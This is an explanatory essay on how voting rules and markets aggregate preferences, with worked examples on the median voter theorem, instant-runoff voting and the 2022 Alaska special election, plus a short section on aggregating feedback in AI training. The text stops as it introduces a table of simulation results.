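# How well voting and markets represent the full distribution of preferences

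## What does it mean to represent everyone's preferences?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet disagreed about how to elect one person from several candidates, and it is now relevant to economics, political science, philosophy and computer science. Its basic difficulty is that people want different things while many decisions have a single result, so some people's preferences will shape the result more than others'. A country has one president at a time, a town either builds a bridge or does not, and a manufacturer can afford to make only a limited number of models.

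A preference distribution records how many people in a population hold each set of preferences. It leaves out names, so a tally of how many voters cast each possible ballot is enough to record it. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single outcome, ranking or set of winners. Formally, it is a function, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, two sets of instructions that always give the same result from the same votes count as the same rule.

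Choosing a voting rule is fairly simple with two options but harder with three or more. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds.

It also matters what people report. A ranking gives only an order, such as park above pool above library. A utility function gives each option a number, so it also shows how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Someone with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for these options would cast the same ranked ballot as someone with 10, 1 and 0. But adding different people's utilities makes sense only if they are on a common scale. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 showed that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet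 five plausible conditions. Arrow thought comparisons of utility between people were meaningless. Amartya Sen answered that a planner judging social welfare may need such comparisons, even if an election cannot collect them. The dispute is partly about what welfare is, because comparisons are easier to justify if welfare is a list of objective goods than if it is a private feeling.

### A hundred people on a line

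Suppose 100 people have views on how much their town should spend on parks, and those views fit on a line from 0 to 10. Forty people are at 2, fifteen at 5 and forty-five at 9. There are three options, also at 2, 5 and 9. Between any two, each person prefers the one closer to their own view.

This is a small example of what political scientists call a spatial model. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (Elkind, Skowron and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-dimensional version whose axes could be taxation and immigration. A single line is cruder, but anyone can check the counts by hand.

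The people at 2 rank the options 2, 5, 9, and the people at 9 rank them 9, 5, 2. The fifteen people at 5 rank them 5, 2, 9, because option 2 is three steps away and option 9 is four. That one-step difference will decide an election described below.

The median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, is at 5, because the fiftieth and fifty-first people from the left both belong to the group of fifteen. The mean position is (40 × 2 + 15 × 5 + 45 × 9) / 100 = 5.6, where there are no voters and no option. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how far out people are. If all forty-five people at 9 moved to 10, the mean would rise to 6.05 and the median would stay at 5.

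If they vote under plurality rule, each person names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Option 9 wins with 45 votes, although the other 55 people all rank it last.

In instant-runoff voting, voters rank all the options. If no option has a majority of first choices, the option with the fewest is eliminated and each of its ballots goes to that voter's next choice. This repeats until an option has a majority. Here, option 5 is eliminated with 15 first choices, its ballots go to option 2, and option 2 wins 55 to 45. If those 15 voters had been at 6 instead, they would still have ranked option 5 first, but their second choice would have been option 9, which would have won 60 to 40.

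A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Option 5 is the Condorcet winner here because it beats option 2 by 60 to 40 and option 9 by 55 to 45. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so with three options a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Option 5 gets 40 points from the people at 2, 30 from its own supporters and 45 from the people at 9, for a total of 115, the highest of the three.

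| Count | Option 2 | Option 5 | Option 9 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first choices | 40 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
| Instant runoff: second round | 55 | out | 45 | 2 |
| Head-to-head: 5 against 2 | 40 | 60 | – | 5 |
| Head-to-head: 5 against 9 | – | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| Head-to-head: 2 against 9 | 55 | – | 45 | 2 |
| Borda points | 95 | 115 | 90 | 5 |

The same hundred people, voting honestly and with the same preferences, can elect any of the three options depending on the voting rule.

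Condorcet's test and Borda's points agree here, but they can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which candidate C beats each rival head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10. Yet B has 44 Borda points to C's 38, because all 21 voters put B above D, the weakest serious candidate, while seven put D above C. Condorcet's test records only that B and C both beat D, while Borda's points also reflect the margins. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about whether B or C deserves to win.

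There may also be no Condorcet winner at all. Suppose three voters must choose between a park, a pool and a library:

- Ana ranks them park, pool, library.
- Ben ranks them pool, library, park.
- Cho ranks them library, park, pool.

The park beats the pool by two votes to one, with Ana and Cho voting for the park. The pool beats the library by two to one, and the library beats the park by two to one. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Majority voting produces no consistent ranking here, even though each voter has one. Whichever option the three adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative. Plurality and Borda both end in a three-way tie. A cycle cannot arise among the hundred people on the line, because everyone's preference falls steadily on either side of a favourite point on one shared line (part of what the median voter theorem establishes).

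### Centre, average welfare and spread

We need a standard to say that one of these results represents the hundred people better than another, and at least three are in common use.

An outcome can sit at the centre of the distribution. Option 5 is both the median position and the available option nearest to the mean. It is an attractive compromise because nobody is more than four steps away from it, whereas options 2 and 9 each leave a large group seven steps away. However, it is the first choice of only fifteen people.

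An outcome can instead maximise average welfare, the standard utilitarians favour. If each step of distance reduces everyone's welfare equally, the average loss is 3.6 steps under option 2, 3.0 under option 5 and 3.4 under option 9, so option 5 wins again. That agreement depends on how much each step matters to each person. Suppose each step reduces welfare twice as much for the people at 9 as for anyone else, perhaps because they live beside the neglected parks. The total loss is then 40 × 3 + 45 × 4 × 2 = 480 under option 5 and 40 × 7 + 15 × 4 = 340 under option 9. Option 9 now maximises average welfare, even though no ranking, and therefore no number in the table, has changed.

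An outcome can also reproduce the spread of preferences, so that 40 per cent of whatever the group produces lies at 2, 15 per cent at 5 and 45 per cent at 9. This idea goes back at least to John Adams, who wanted a representative assembly to be "in miniature, an exact portrait of the people at large" (*Thoughts on Government*, 1776). Elkind and colleagues propose a more measurable version for parliaments, in which the distribution of winners should be as close as possible to the distribution of voters. The idea is related to what Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, one of four views of representation listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, along with the formalistic, symbolic and substantive views.

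Matching the spread of preferences requires more than being fair to the typical person. A parliament made up only of moderates could have the same average opinion as its voters and still leave out most of the opinions they hold.

### Why a single decision cannot reproduce the spread

An indivisible decision produces a single outcome. In the example, that outcome can give at most 45 people exactly what they want, and the other 55 get something else. No ballot can improve on this, even with complete information about the voters, because there is still only one outcome.

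In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, Aziz (2020) uses two people with opposite preferences to show that a rule that always picks a single option cannot treat both people and options alike. Suppose the rule picks A given their two votes. If the two people swap ballots, a rule that treats people alike must still pick A. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the labels on the options, so a rule that treats options alike must now pick B.

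Aziz's remedy is to divide the outcome by drawing lots with equal chances, giving each option half the time, or, if the decision recurs, choosing each option equally often. All three have the same mathematical form, a set of shares that add up to one. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) start from the position that picking one fixed public outcome is unfair on its face. Mixing comes naturally in their examples, such as a club that spreads its weekly meetings over several days or a public broadcaster that divides its hours between languages. They also say that fairness to groups would require that if 10 per cent of the people share the same preferences, that group should like the outcome at least 10 per cent of the time. This is a form of proportionality, the requirement that a group sharing a preference gets influence in line with its size.

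For the hundred people on the line, a lottery can match the target exactly by drawing one person at random and adopting that person's favourite. This gives option 2 a 40 per cent chance, option 5 a 15 per cent chance and option 9 a 45 per cent chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig describe this procedure, usually called random dictatorship, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), and note that it has a high degree of fairness when every voter has the same chance of being drawn.

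The lottery matches the spread of preferences, but if each step counts as the same loss for everyone, its average expected loss is 3.42 steps, against 3.0 for adopting option 5. The people at 9 do better than they would under the compromise, with an expected loss of 3.4 steps instead of 4. Everyone else does worse, including the forty people at 2, who have a 45 per cent chance of an outcome seven steps from their preferred option. A single draw also reflects the spread only in its probabilities, because the option it selects applies to everyone. Aziz concedes that many people dislike settling important matters by a coin toss, and *Fair mixing* treats a single definite outcome as the better choice for rare, high-stakes votes. The case for mixing is strongest where decisions recur or a budget can be split.

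Electing several winners is the more familiar way to divide an outcome. A council of 20 seats could hold eight members from position 2, three from position 5 and nine from position 9, the same proportions as among the hundred voters. But having more seats does not guarantee this. In a sample election from experiments by Elkind and colleagues, the candidates with the highest Borda scores formed a committee of very similar people, while a rule designed to give each sizeable group its own winner produced a committee spread across the whole electorate. Even a perfectly proportional council faces the same problem if it then has to pass one law by majority. Its members would back option 5 over option 2 by 12 votes to 8, and over option 9 by 11 to 9, as their voters would have done.

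Markets avoid this step for many goods. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), called the market a system of "effectively proportional representation" because a buyer who wants a tie of an unpopular colour can have one without winning over a majority. If the three options were products, a shop could stock all of them. Friedman acknowledged that this does not work for indivisible matters such as national defence. Citizens who want different amounts of defence can argue and vote, but afterwards everyone has to conform to the result. His comparison overstates how representative markets are, since purchases are weighted by the money spent rather than counted equally for each person.

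### Combining preferences in AI training

AI developers face the same problem when they train a system towards one objective. A common method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

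Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats the people making the comparisons as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. This does little harm when people mostly agree, but when their values conflict, fitting one score is a way of aggregating their preferences, and it settles the trade-offs between those values without anyone having chosen how. Writing the principles down first does not avoid this, because someone still has to decide whose principles to include and which takes priority when two conflict.

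*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the choice of a rule for combining preferences a value judgment, because different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide which people to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Developers have an easier task than a legislature in one way, because a chatbot can give different people different answers, while a defence budget applies to everyone. They don't use this advantage if a single score ranks the answers in the same order for everyone.

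## When does an election choose the middle?

When the hundred people voted on parks, option 5 beat both rivals head to head but lost under plurality rule and instant-runoff voting. In 1948 Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, worked out conditions under which the middle option must win. His median voter theorem is the usual reason for expecting democracies to choose moderate policies, but many elections don't meet its conditions.

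### Black's theorem

Black imagined a committee with an odd number of members choosing among motions that can be placed along a line. He assumed that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preference can fall faster on one side than the other, so a member who wants 5 may prefer 8 to 4. As Aldrich (2023) explains, the theorem also depends on procedure. Anyone must be able to propose any option at any time, and the committee must vote on two options at a time, with each member backing the one they prefer.

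Under these conditions the median member's favourite beats every other option. The median member prefers it to any option on its right, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further left, because the other option is even further from their favourite in the same direction. Together they are a majority. The same argument applies to any option on its left, with the directions reversed. If nobody proposes the median member's favourite, and people prefer whichever option is nearer to their own favourite, the option nearest to the median member's favourite wins.

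Black's conditions also rule out majority cycles, so head-to-head votes rank all the options consistently. Aldrich notes that this does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because Arrow required a rule to work for every possible set of preferences, while Black allowed only single-peaked ones.

But the theorem covers only head-to-head votes. With three candidates on one ballot, the median candidate may never face the others one at a time, which is how option 5 could lose.

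### Two parties competing for votes

Many textbooks use the name "median voter theorem" for a different claim, that parties move to the centre to win votes. Hindmoor, in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, describes how this claim took the name of Black's theorem and became associated with Downs. The idea is older than both of them. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling observed that the US Democrats, once opposed to protective tariffs, were moving towards the Republican position. In a passage that Miller quotes, Hotelling added that the Democrats had little to fear from committed free traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans.

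*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) assumes that parties want office only for its income, prestige and power, and choose whatever policies win the most votes. Suppose two of these parties compete for the votes of the hundred townspeople, starting at 2 and 9. The party at 2 wins by 55 to 45. The party at 9 can then move to 7 and win by 60 to 40, but the party at 2 can respond by moving to 4 and win by 55 to 45 again. This continues until both parties are at 5, where neither can gain by moving.

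Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, gives a short proof that no pair of positions is stable unless both parties are at the median. A losing party can always do better by copying the winner's platform and tying, so the parties must tie in any stable pair. If either party in a tie is away from the median, its opponent can move to a position that beats it.

Black claims that the median would beat any alternative in a head-to-head vote. Downs claims that two parties will both offer it. Black can be right even when Downs is wrong. If the parties stay at 2 and 9, the median, option 5, would still beat either of them, but neither party offers it.

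Candidates can converge on the median even if they care only about policy. In a version Duggan describes, they do so when their own ideals lie on opposite sides of the median and they can predict how everyone will vote. A candidate who insists on a favourite platform and loses must live under the opponent's policy, so each has a reason to compromise.

Downs expected convergence only in some electorates. On his scale from 0 to 100, parties starting at 25 and 75 both move towards 50 if most voters cluster there. If voters cluster towards the two ends, and people at the extremes stay at home when the parties look alike, each party gains more by moving outwards. The townspeople, 85 of whom are at 2 or 9, look more like this second electorate. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen assumptions behind the standard result, including a single round of voting and voters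 who care only about policy. He argues that dropping almost any of them is likely to keep the parties apart, and points out that US senators from the same state but different parties can have very different voting records.

### Extreme views and exaggeration

Even where the median does win, it reflects very little of the distribution. The median stayed at 5 when the forty-five people at 9 moved to 10. It would also stay at 5 if they moved from 9 to 6 instead, although the mean would fall from 5.6 to 4.25. A town in which everybody wanted 5 would get the same policy as this one, where 85 people want something else.

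In a polarised population, however, the median can move a long way when a few people near the middle change their minds. If six of the fifteen people at 5 joined the group at 9, the median would jump from 5 to 9, while the mean would rise only to 5.84.

Because distance does not matter, the median is hard to manipulate. Suppose the town asks everyone to write down their ideal level of spending and adopts the median. Someone who wants 9 gains nothing by writing 10, since both numbers are above the median of 5, and writing a number below 5 could only move the result further from 9. The same applies in reverse to people who want 2, and people who want 5 already get it. Nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others write, and no group can coordinate its answers so that some members gain and none lose.

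When answers are averaged, people can gain by exaggerating. Honest answers give a mean of 5.6, but the forty-five people who want 9 can raise it to 6.05 by writing 10. If the forty people who want 2 respond by writing 0, the mean falls to 5.25, and the fifteen people in the middle can then bring it to exactly 5 by writing 3⅓. Now all one hundred answers are false, and nobody can gain by changing theirs. The result also depends on the range of numbers allowed. If people could write numbers up to 20, the group of forty-five could write 20 and get exactly 9, even if everyone else wrote 0.

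Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, when preferences are single-peaked, the rules that treat all voters alike and give nobody a reason to lie are essentially variations on the median. The variations add fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones, which moves the result away from the median of the real votes. The consortium of companies that produced Iran's oil adopted a similar rule in 1954. Each year it chose the highest output for which members holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that amount or more.

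This protection against manipulation disappears if people may rank the options in any order. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule for choosing among three or more options can then be manipulated in some cases, unless it is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule when preferences are single-peaked, because single-peakedness excludes many of those orders.

### When voters respond gradually

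In Downs's model, a voter at 5 is certain to choose a party at 4 over one at 7, and certain to switch if the second party moves to 5.9. Real voters may also like a candidate's character or have a lifelong attachment to one party, and parties cannot observe exactly how strong these feelings are. Models of probabilistic voting therefore treat each vote as a probability that changes gradually as the platforms move. In *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, Hinich (1977) used such a model to argue that "the median voter result is an artifact".

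Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, set out the reasoning for two parties that promise money to different groups, and it carries over to a single line. Party A chooses platform *x* and party B chooses *y*. If voter *i* gets utility *uᵢ* from a platform, the probability that *i* votes for A is

*Pᵢ = Fᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))*

Here *Fᵢ* is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as A's platform becomes more attractive to *i* than B's. Its slope, *fᵢ*, measures how many extra votes, on average, A gets from *i* for one more unit of utility. Party A wants the largest expected vote, so at its best platform a small move must gain as many votes as it loses. Party B faces the same problem, and in equilibrium the two platforms coincide, so the difference in utility is zero for everyone. The first-order condition is then

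*Σ fᵢ(0) × uᵢ′(x) = 0*

where *uᵢ′(x)* is the change in *i*'s utility from a small move in the platform. If each person's loss grows with the square of their distance from the platform, the solution is a weighted mean of everyone's favourite points, with *fᵢ(0)* as the weights.

With equal weights, both parties in the town choose 5.6. If the people at 2 are twice as responsive as everyone else, both choose (80 × 2 + 15 × 5 + 45 × 9) / 140, or about 4.6. The group at 2 now has more swing voters, people whose votes depend on what the parties offer, though nobody's views on parks have changed. The parties' choice of the mean also depends on the assumption of squared losses. If each step away from a voter's preferred position reduces that voter's welfare by the same amount, total welfare is highest at the median, and with equal weights both parties choose 5.

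Lindbeck and Weibull's own condition applies when parties divide a fixed budget among groups of voters. At equilibrium, one more unit of money per head must win the same expected number of votes per head from every group. If every voter has the same chance of leaning towards either party, the parties choose the same income distribution as a utilitarian government would. Otherwise they favour groups without strong loyalties. In one case that Lindbeck and Weibull describe, poorer voters lean towards one party and richer voters towards the other. Both parties then give so much to middle earners that this group ends up with the highest incomes.

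Other assumptions about how voters respond lead to other kinds of average. In Coughlin and Nitzan's *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981), a voter's chance of choosing a party is that party's share of the total utility the two platforms offer the voter. The parties then maximise the product of everyone's utilities instead of the sum. Very low utilities reduce a product sharply, so utilities of 9 and 1 have a higher sum than 4 and 4 but a lower product.

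In these models, competition for votes reflects how strongly people care, which a simple count of heads cannot do. Pivato (2013) cautions in *Statistical utilitarianism* that the models assume utility affects everyone's voting probabilities in the same way, which is already a comparison between people's utilities. If some people's votes respond less to utility than others', a loyal supporter with a desperate need can count for less than a mildly interested swing voter. Downs argued that influence is also unequal when information takes time or money to get, because parties then need money and persuaders to reach voters, and people who can supply them have more influence than their single vote gives them.

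Hinich's "artifact" claim has also drawn objections, notably from Banks and Duggan in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*. Duggan explains that if voters are only slightly unpredictable, no fixed pair of platforms is stable, so the parties have to randomise. Their choices concentrate around the median as the uncertainty shrinks, so a little uncertainty does not make them jump to the mean. The mean result can apply when the parties have a good deal of uncertainty about voters' loyalties, but if they are instead uncertain about voters' positions on the line, they meet at the median of all the positions that voters might hold.

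### Two or more issues

Black's reasoning depends on the options lying on a single line. Suppose five people are choosing how much to spend on parks and on roads. One is happy with the current budget, and the others want more parks, fewer parks, more roads and fewer roads. The current budget is stable, because any change that pleases one of these four displeases the person who wants the opposite. Now suppose the person who wants more roads also wants slightly more parks. That person, the one who wants more parks and the one who wants fewer roads form a majority that will vote for slightly more parks and a tiny cut to roads.

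Charles Plott proved in 1967 that this fragility is general. When there are several issues, an option that no majority can beat must be one voter's favourite, and all the other voters must form pairs that want to move in exactly opposite directions. Black and R. A. Newing had found the same difficulty in 1951 for three voters and two issues. Schofield showed in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) that for almost all preferences, no stable option exists when there are at least two issues and an odd number of voters, or at least three issues and an even number.

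Without a stable option, much can depend on the order of votes. Suppose three districts share a budget of 90, each caring only about its own share, and an agenda-setter proposes these changes in turn:

| Vote | Current shares: North, East, West | Proposed shares | Districts that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 0 | North and East |
| 2 | 40, 40, 0 | 0, 45, 10 | East and West |
| 3 | 0, 45, 10 | 10, 0, 15 | North and West |
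| 4 | 10, 0, 15 | 20, 20, 20 | All three |

Every proposal passes, the last one unanimously, and each district ends up with 20 instead of 30.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such sequences are very common when voters prefer options closer to their ideal. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to a much larger class of preferences. McKelvey showed that a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any starting point to almost any other, including outcomes that everyone likes less than an available alternative. His results and Schofield's work became known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

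The theorem shows that a route exists, but following it takes an agenda-setter who can keep making proposals and voters who never look ahead. East would be foolish to support the second proposal if it could foresee the third. Geometry also limits the agenda-setter. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller analyse the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. When people prefer nearer options, a single vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most the width of this circle. They also find that leading a series of votes towards the centre is much easier than leading it away.

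Two competing parties also have reason to stay fairly central. Platform A covers platform B if A beats B and also beats every platform that B beats. A party has little reason to choose B, since A does better. The platforms that no other platform covers form the uncovered set, which tends to lie near the middle of the voters. Duggan reports that when vote-seeking parties randomise their platforms over several issues, they choose only from a closely related central set. He regards this as an answer to the political scientist William Riker, who took the lack of a stable platform as evidence that democracy is inherently unstable. Duggan instead sees that lack as a reason for candidates to be unpredictable within limits.

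Institutions can also create stability. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Shepsle considered legislatures that vote on one issue at a time. If people's views on roads do not depend on what happens to parks, each vote has a median and the combined result is stable under that procedure. A majority might still prefer a different package, but the rules do not allow a vote on packages. Whoever divides up the issues therefore has some of the power that McKelvey showed an agenda-setter can have.

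Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite, however many issues there are. Roughly, opinions must thin out smoothly from a single centre, which excludes electorates as divided as the hundred people on the line. However, a 64 per cent rule lets 37 per cent of voters block any change, including a change away from a bad policy.

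Actual politics looks much less chaotic than the theorem allows. McMurray cites Gordon Tullock's 1981 observation that the predicted instability does not appear in practice. Grofman draws a similar conclusion from a long-running international study of party manifestos, in which each party tends to stay within its own fairly small range of positions. The parties do not wander at random across the issues, nor do they gather at the centre.

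## When does an election choose a position away from the middle?

The median voter theorem guarantees a win for the middle option only when voters compare it with one rival at a time. Most elections put several candidates on one ballot, usually after parties have chosen their nominees, and many people don't vote. The winning position can then be far from the middle, even when everyone's views fit on a single line.

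### The centre squeeze

A candidate in the centre competes for votes on both sides, while a candidate near one end competes on only one. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and prefer the nearest candidate, and the candidates stand at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The centrist gets everyone between the halfway points, 0.3 and 0.7, which is 40 per cent of the vote. The other two get 30 per cent each. Under instant-runoff voting, one of these two drops out and the centrist wins the second round with 70 per cent.

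If the two outer candidates move in to 0.25 and 0.75, the centrist keeps only the voters between 0.375 and 0.625, or 25 per cent, and is eliminated first. The centrist would have beaten either rival head to head, by 62.5 per cent to 37.5.

Voting theorists call this the centre squeeze. If the rivals stand at *c* and 1 − *c*, the centrist gets ½ − *c* of the vote and each rival gets ¼ + *c*/2, so the centrist comes last when *c* is greater than 1/6. In this example, the rivals squeeze out the centrist by moving towards the middle. A squeeze can also happen when voters cluster near the ends, which is how option 5 lost in the town's vote on parks.

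Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, modelled an increasingly polarised electorate with one candidate at the median and one rival drawn at random from the voters on each side. Voters who move outwards become more likely to prefer one of the rivals, but the rivals also tend to be more extreme, which makes the centrist the closest candidate for a wider range of voters. The centrist gains if only people who are already far out move further, but loses if moderate voters move outwards too. Atkinson and Ganz think American survey data look more like the second case. A centrist who can choose a position may still win, but has to move further from the median as polarisation grows.

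### Alaska's special election of August 2022

Alaska held its first statewide instant-runoff election on 16 August 2022, to fill the US House seat left vacant by the death of Don Young. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. The state later published the rankings on every scanned ballot. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) uses these rankings to compile the totals below. They match the totals calculated independently in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022).

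| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. About half of Begich's ballots went to Palin and 29 per cent to Peltola. The rest had no second choice marked, so they were not counted in the final round. Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Peltola's total was 51.5 per cent of the ballots in the final round, but 48.4 per cent of the 188,582 in the first.

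The official count did not use the second choices of Peltola's and Palin's supporters. Those rankings show that Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, which makes Begich the Condorcet winner. The rankings also nearly fit a single line with Begich in the middle, since only 8,297 (about 6 per cent) of the 132,273 voters who gave a second choice put Begich last.

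Palin was a spoiler in this election, a losing candidate whose withdrawal would have changed the winner. Graham-Squire and McCune also found that extra support could have made Peltola lose, and that some Palin supporters, by voting, helped to elect the candidate they liked least. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had switched to Peltola, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Begich would also have won if 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home.

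Whether Begich *should* have won is less clear. He was the first choice of only 28.5 per cent of voters, and Peltola's supporters could reasonably have complained if he had won with the fewest first choices. Other voting rules also produce different winners. The Borda count would have elected Begich, by 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717, if candidates left off a ballot get no points from it. Under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, Clelland thinks Peltola would probably still have won. In a simple model, Begich needed voters to approve an average of 1.36 candidates each to win, but voters in six three-candidate races in St. Louis had averaged only 1.1 or 1.2.

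It is also unclear how often this happens. In 2022 Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one earlier American instant-runoff election in which the Condorcet winner lost, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) article on research by Atkinson, Edward Foley and Ganz reports that the winner was not the most representative candidate in one of three Alaska races in 2022. Three races are too few to establish a rate. But the longer record may understate the risk in elections with three or more serious candidates, because it includes many elections with fewer, where a centre squeeze can't happen.

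Begich and Peltola ran against each other again in 2024, this time without Palin. Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024) reports that Begich won the final round by 51.3 per cent to 48.7. The margin is close to the one in the 2022 ballots, although Peltola was by then the incumbent.

### How far from the centre can the winner be?

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) show in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that there is a limit to how far a squeeze can move the winner from the middle. They call a range of positions an exclusion zone if the winner must come from inside it whenever at least one candidate stands there, wherever the other candidates stand. When voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, instant-runoff voting has an exclusion zone from 1/6 to 5/6.

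To see why, suppose the count has eliminated all but one of the candidates inside the zone. The nearest possible rivals are just outside it, slightly below 1/6 and slightly above 5/6. The gap between them is a little over two-thirds of the line, and the remaining moderate gets half of it, wherever in the zone they stand. That is more than a third of the vote, which can't be the lowest share among three or more candidates. So the count keeps eliminating outsiders until one side has none left. The moderate then gets every vote on that side, is nearer to the centre than any remaining rival, and wins a majority.

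No narrower zone works because, by the formula above, two candidates just inside 1/6 and 5/6 can eliminate a centrist. The guarantee is therefore loose, since a winner at 1/6 would have five-sixths of the electorate on one side. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would choose the candidate nearest the median.

Plurality rule gives no useful guarantee, because any candidate who isn't at the very end of the line can win if enough rivals stand in the right places to divide everyone else's votes into small shares. Tomlinson and colleagues also found that when candidates take random positions, the plurality winner becomes equally likely to come from any part of the line as the number of candidates grows. Under instant-runoff voting, randomly placed candidates produce a winner from outside the zone only when none of them stands inside it. The chance of that is 1 in 27 with three candidates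 and 1 in 243 with five.

Instant-runoff voting can elect a candidate further from the centre than plurality would. If the electorate is symmetric, this can happen only with five or more candidates. Suppose candidates stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under plurality, the centrist wins with 30 per cent of the vote. Under instant-runoff voting, the candidates at the two ends are eliminated first, and their votes go to the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8. This leaves the centrist in last place, so the centrist is eliminated next.

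Polarisation weakens the guarantee and eventually reverses it. The zone depends on a lone moderate getting more than a third of the vote, which becomes harder as voters move outwards. The reversal happens once more than a third of voters are below 1/4 and more than a third are above 3/4. A candidate at 0 and a centrist at 1/2 split their voters at 1/4, so even a candidate at the very end of the line gets more than a third of the vote. The same is true of a candidate at 1, so the centrist gets less than a third and is eliminated.

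Suppose that 40 per cent of voters are in each outer quarter and 20 per cent are between them. With candidates at 0, 1/2 and 1, the centrist gets 20 per cent and drops out first. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that in symmetric electorates this polarised, the winner must come from one of two outer ranges whenever both contain a candidate, however many moderates run. The hundred townspeople are just as divided, though not quite symmetrically, with 40 in one outer quarter and 45 in the other.

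These results assume that voters rank every candidate by distance along one line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, relaxes the assumption of a single line. If voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, as they might be with two independent issues, instant-runoff voting has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole rectangle. Some irregular shapes do have a smaller zone, but the limit on extreme winners is much less dependable when politics has more than one dimension.

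### Simulating elections in every state

American electorates are neither perfectly even nor perfectly symmetric. To model them, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed people in five groups, from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, and built an artificial electorate of 100,000 voters for each state. They picked four of those voters at random as candidates, had everyone rank all four by distance, and found the instant-runoff winner and the Condorcet winner, repeating this 100,000 times per state.

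Instant-runoff winners tended to be further from the state's median voter. In a summary of a draft on Election Law Blog, Foley says this was true in all fifty states, and that the difference was much larger where voters formed two separate clusters. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that instant-runoff voting is least representative in the polarised states where reformers most want to use it, and that other ways of counting ranked ballots would do better.

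In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested whether this conclusion holds when voters behave more realistically. They also questioned how the first team had placed voters, since a strong Democrat need not be far to the left, and someone who rejects both parties need not be a centrist. They instead placed voters by their answers to a question about ideology, which had seven options from very liberal to very conservative. Because many people chose "middle of the road", this produced three clusters. For a more polarised version, they used party leanings to move those people to the left or right.

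In the new simulations, some people ranked only candidates close to them, with cut-offs chosen so that about a third of ballots named just one candidate, as in American elections. Some people didn't vote if no candidate was near enough, and others misjudged where candidates stood. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line of length 1, in four-candidate elections with the more polarised electorates.

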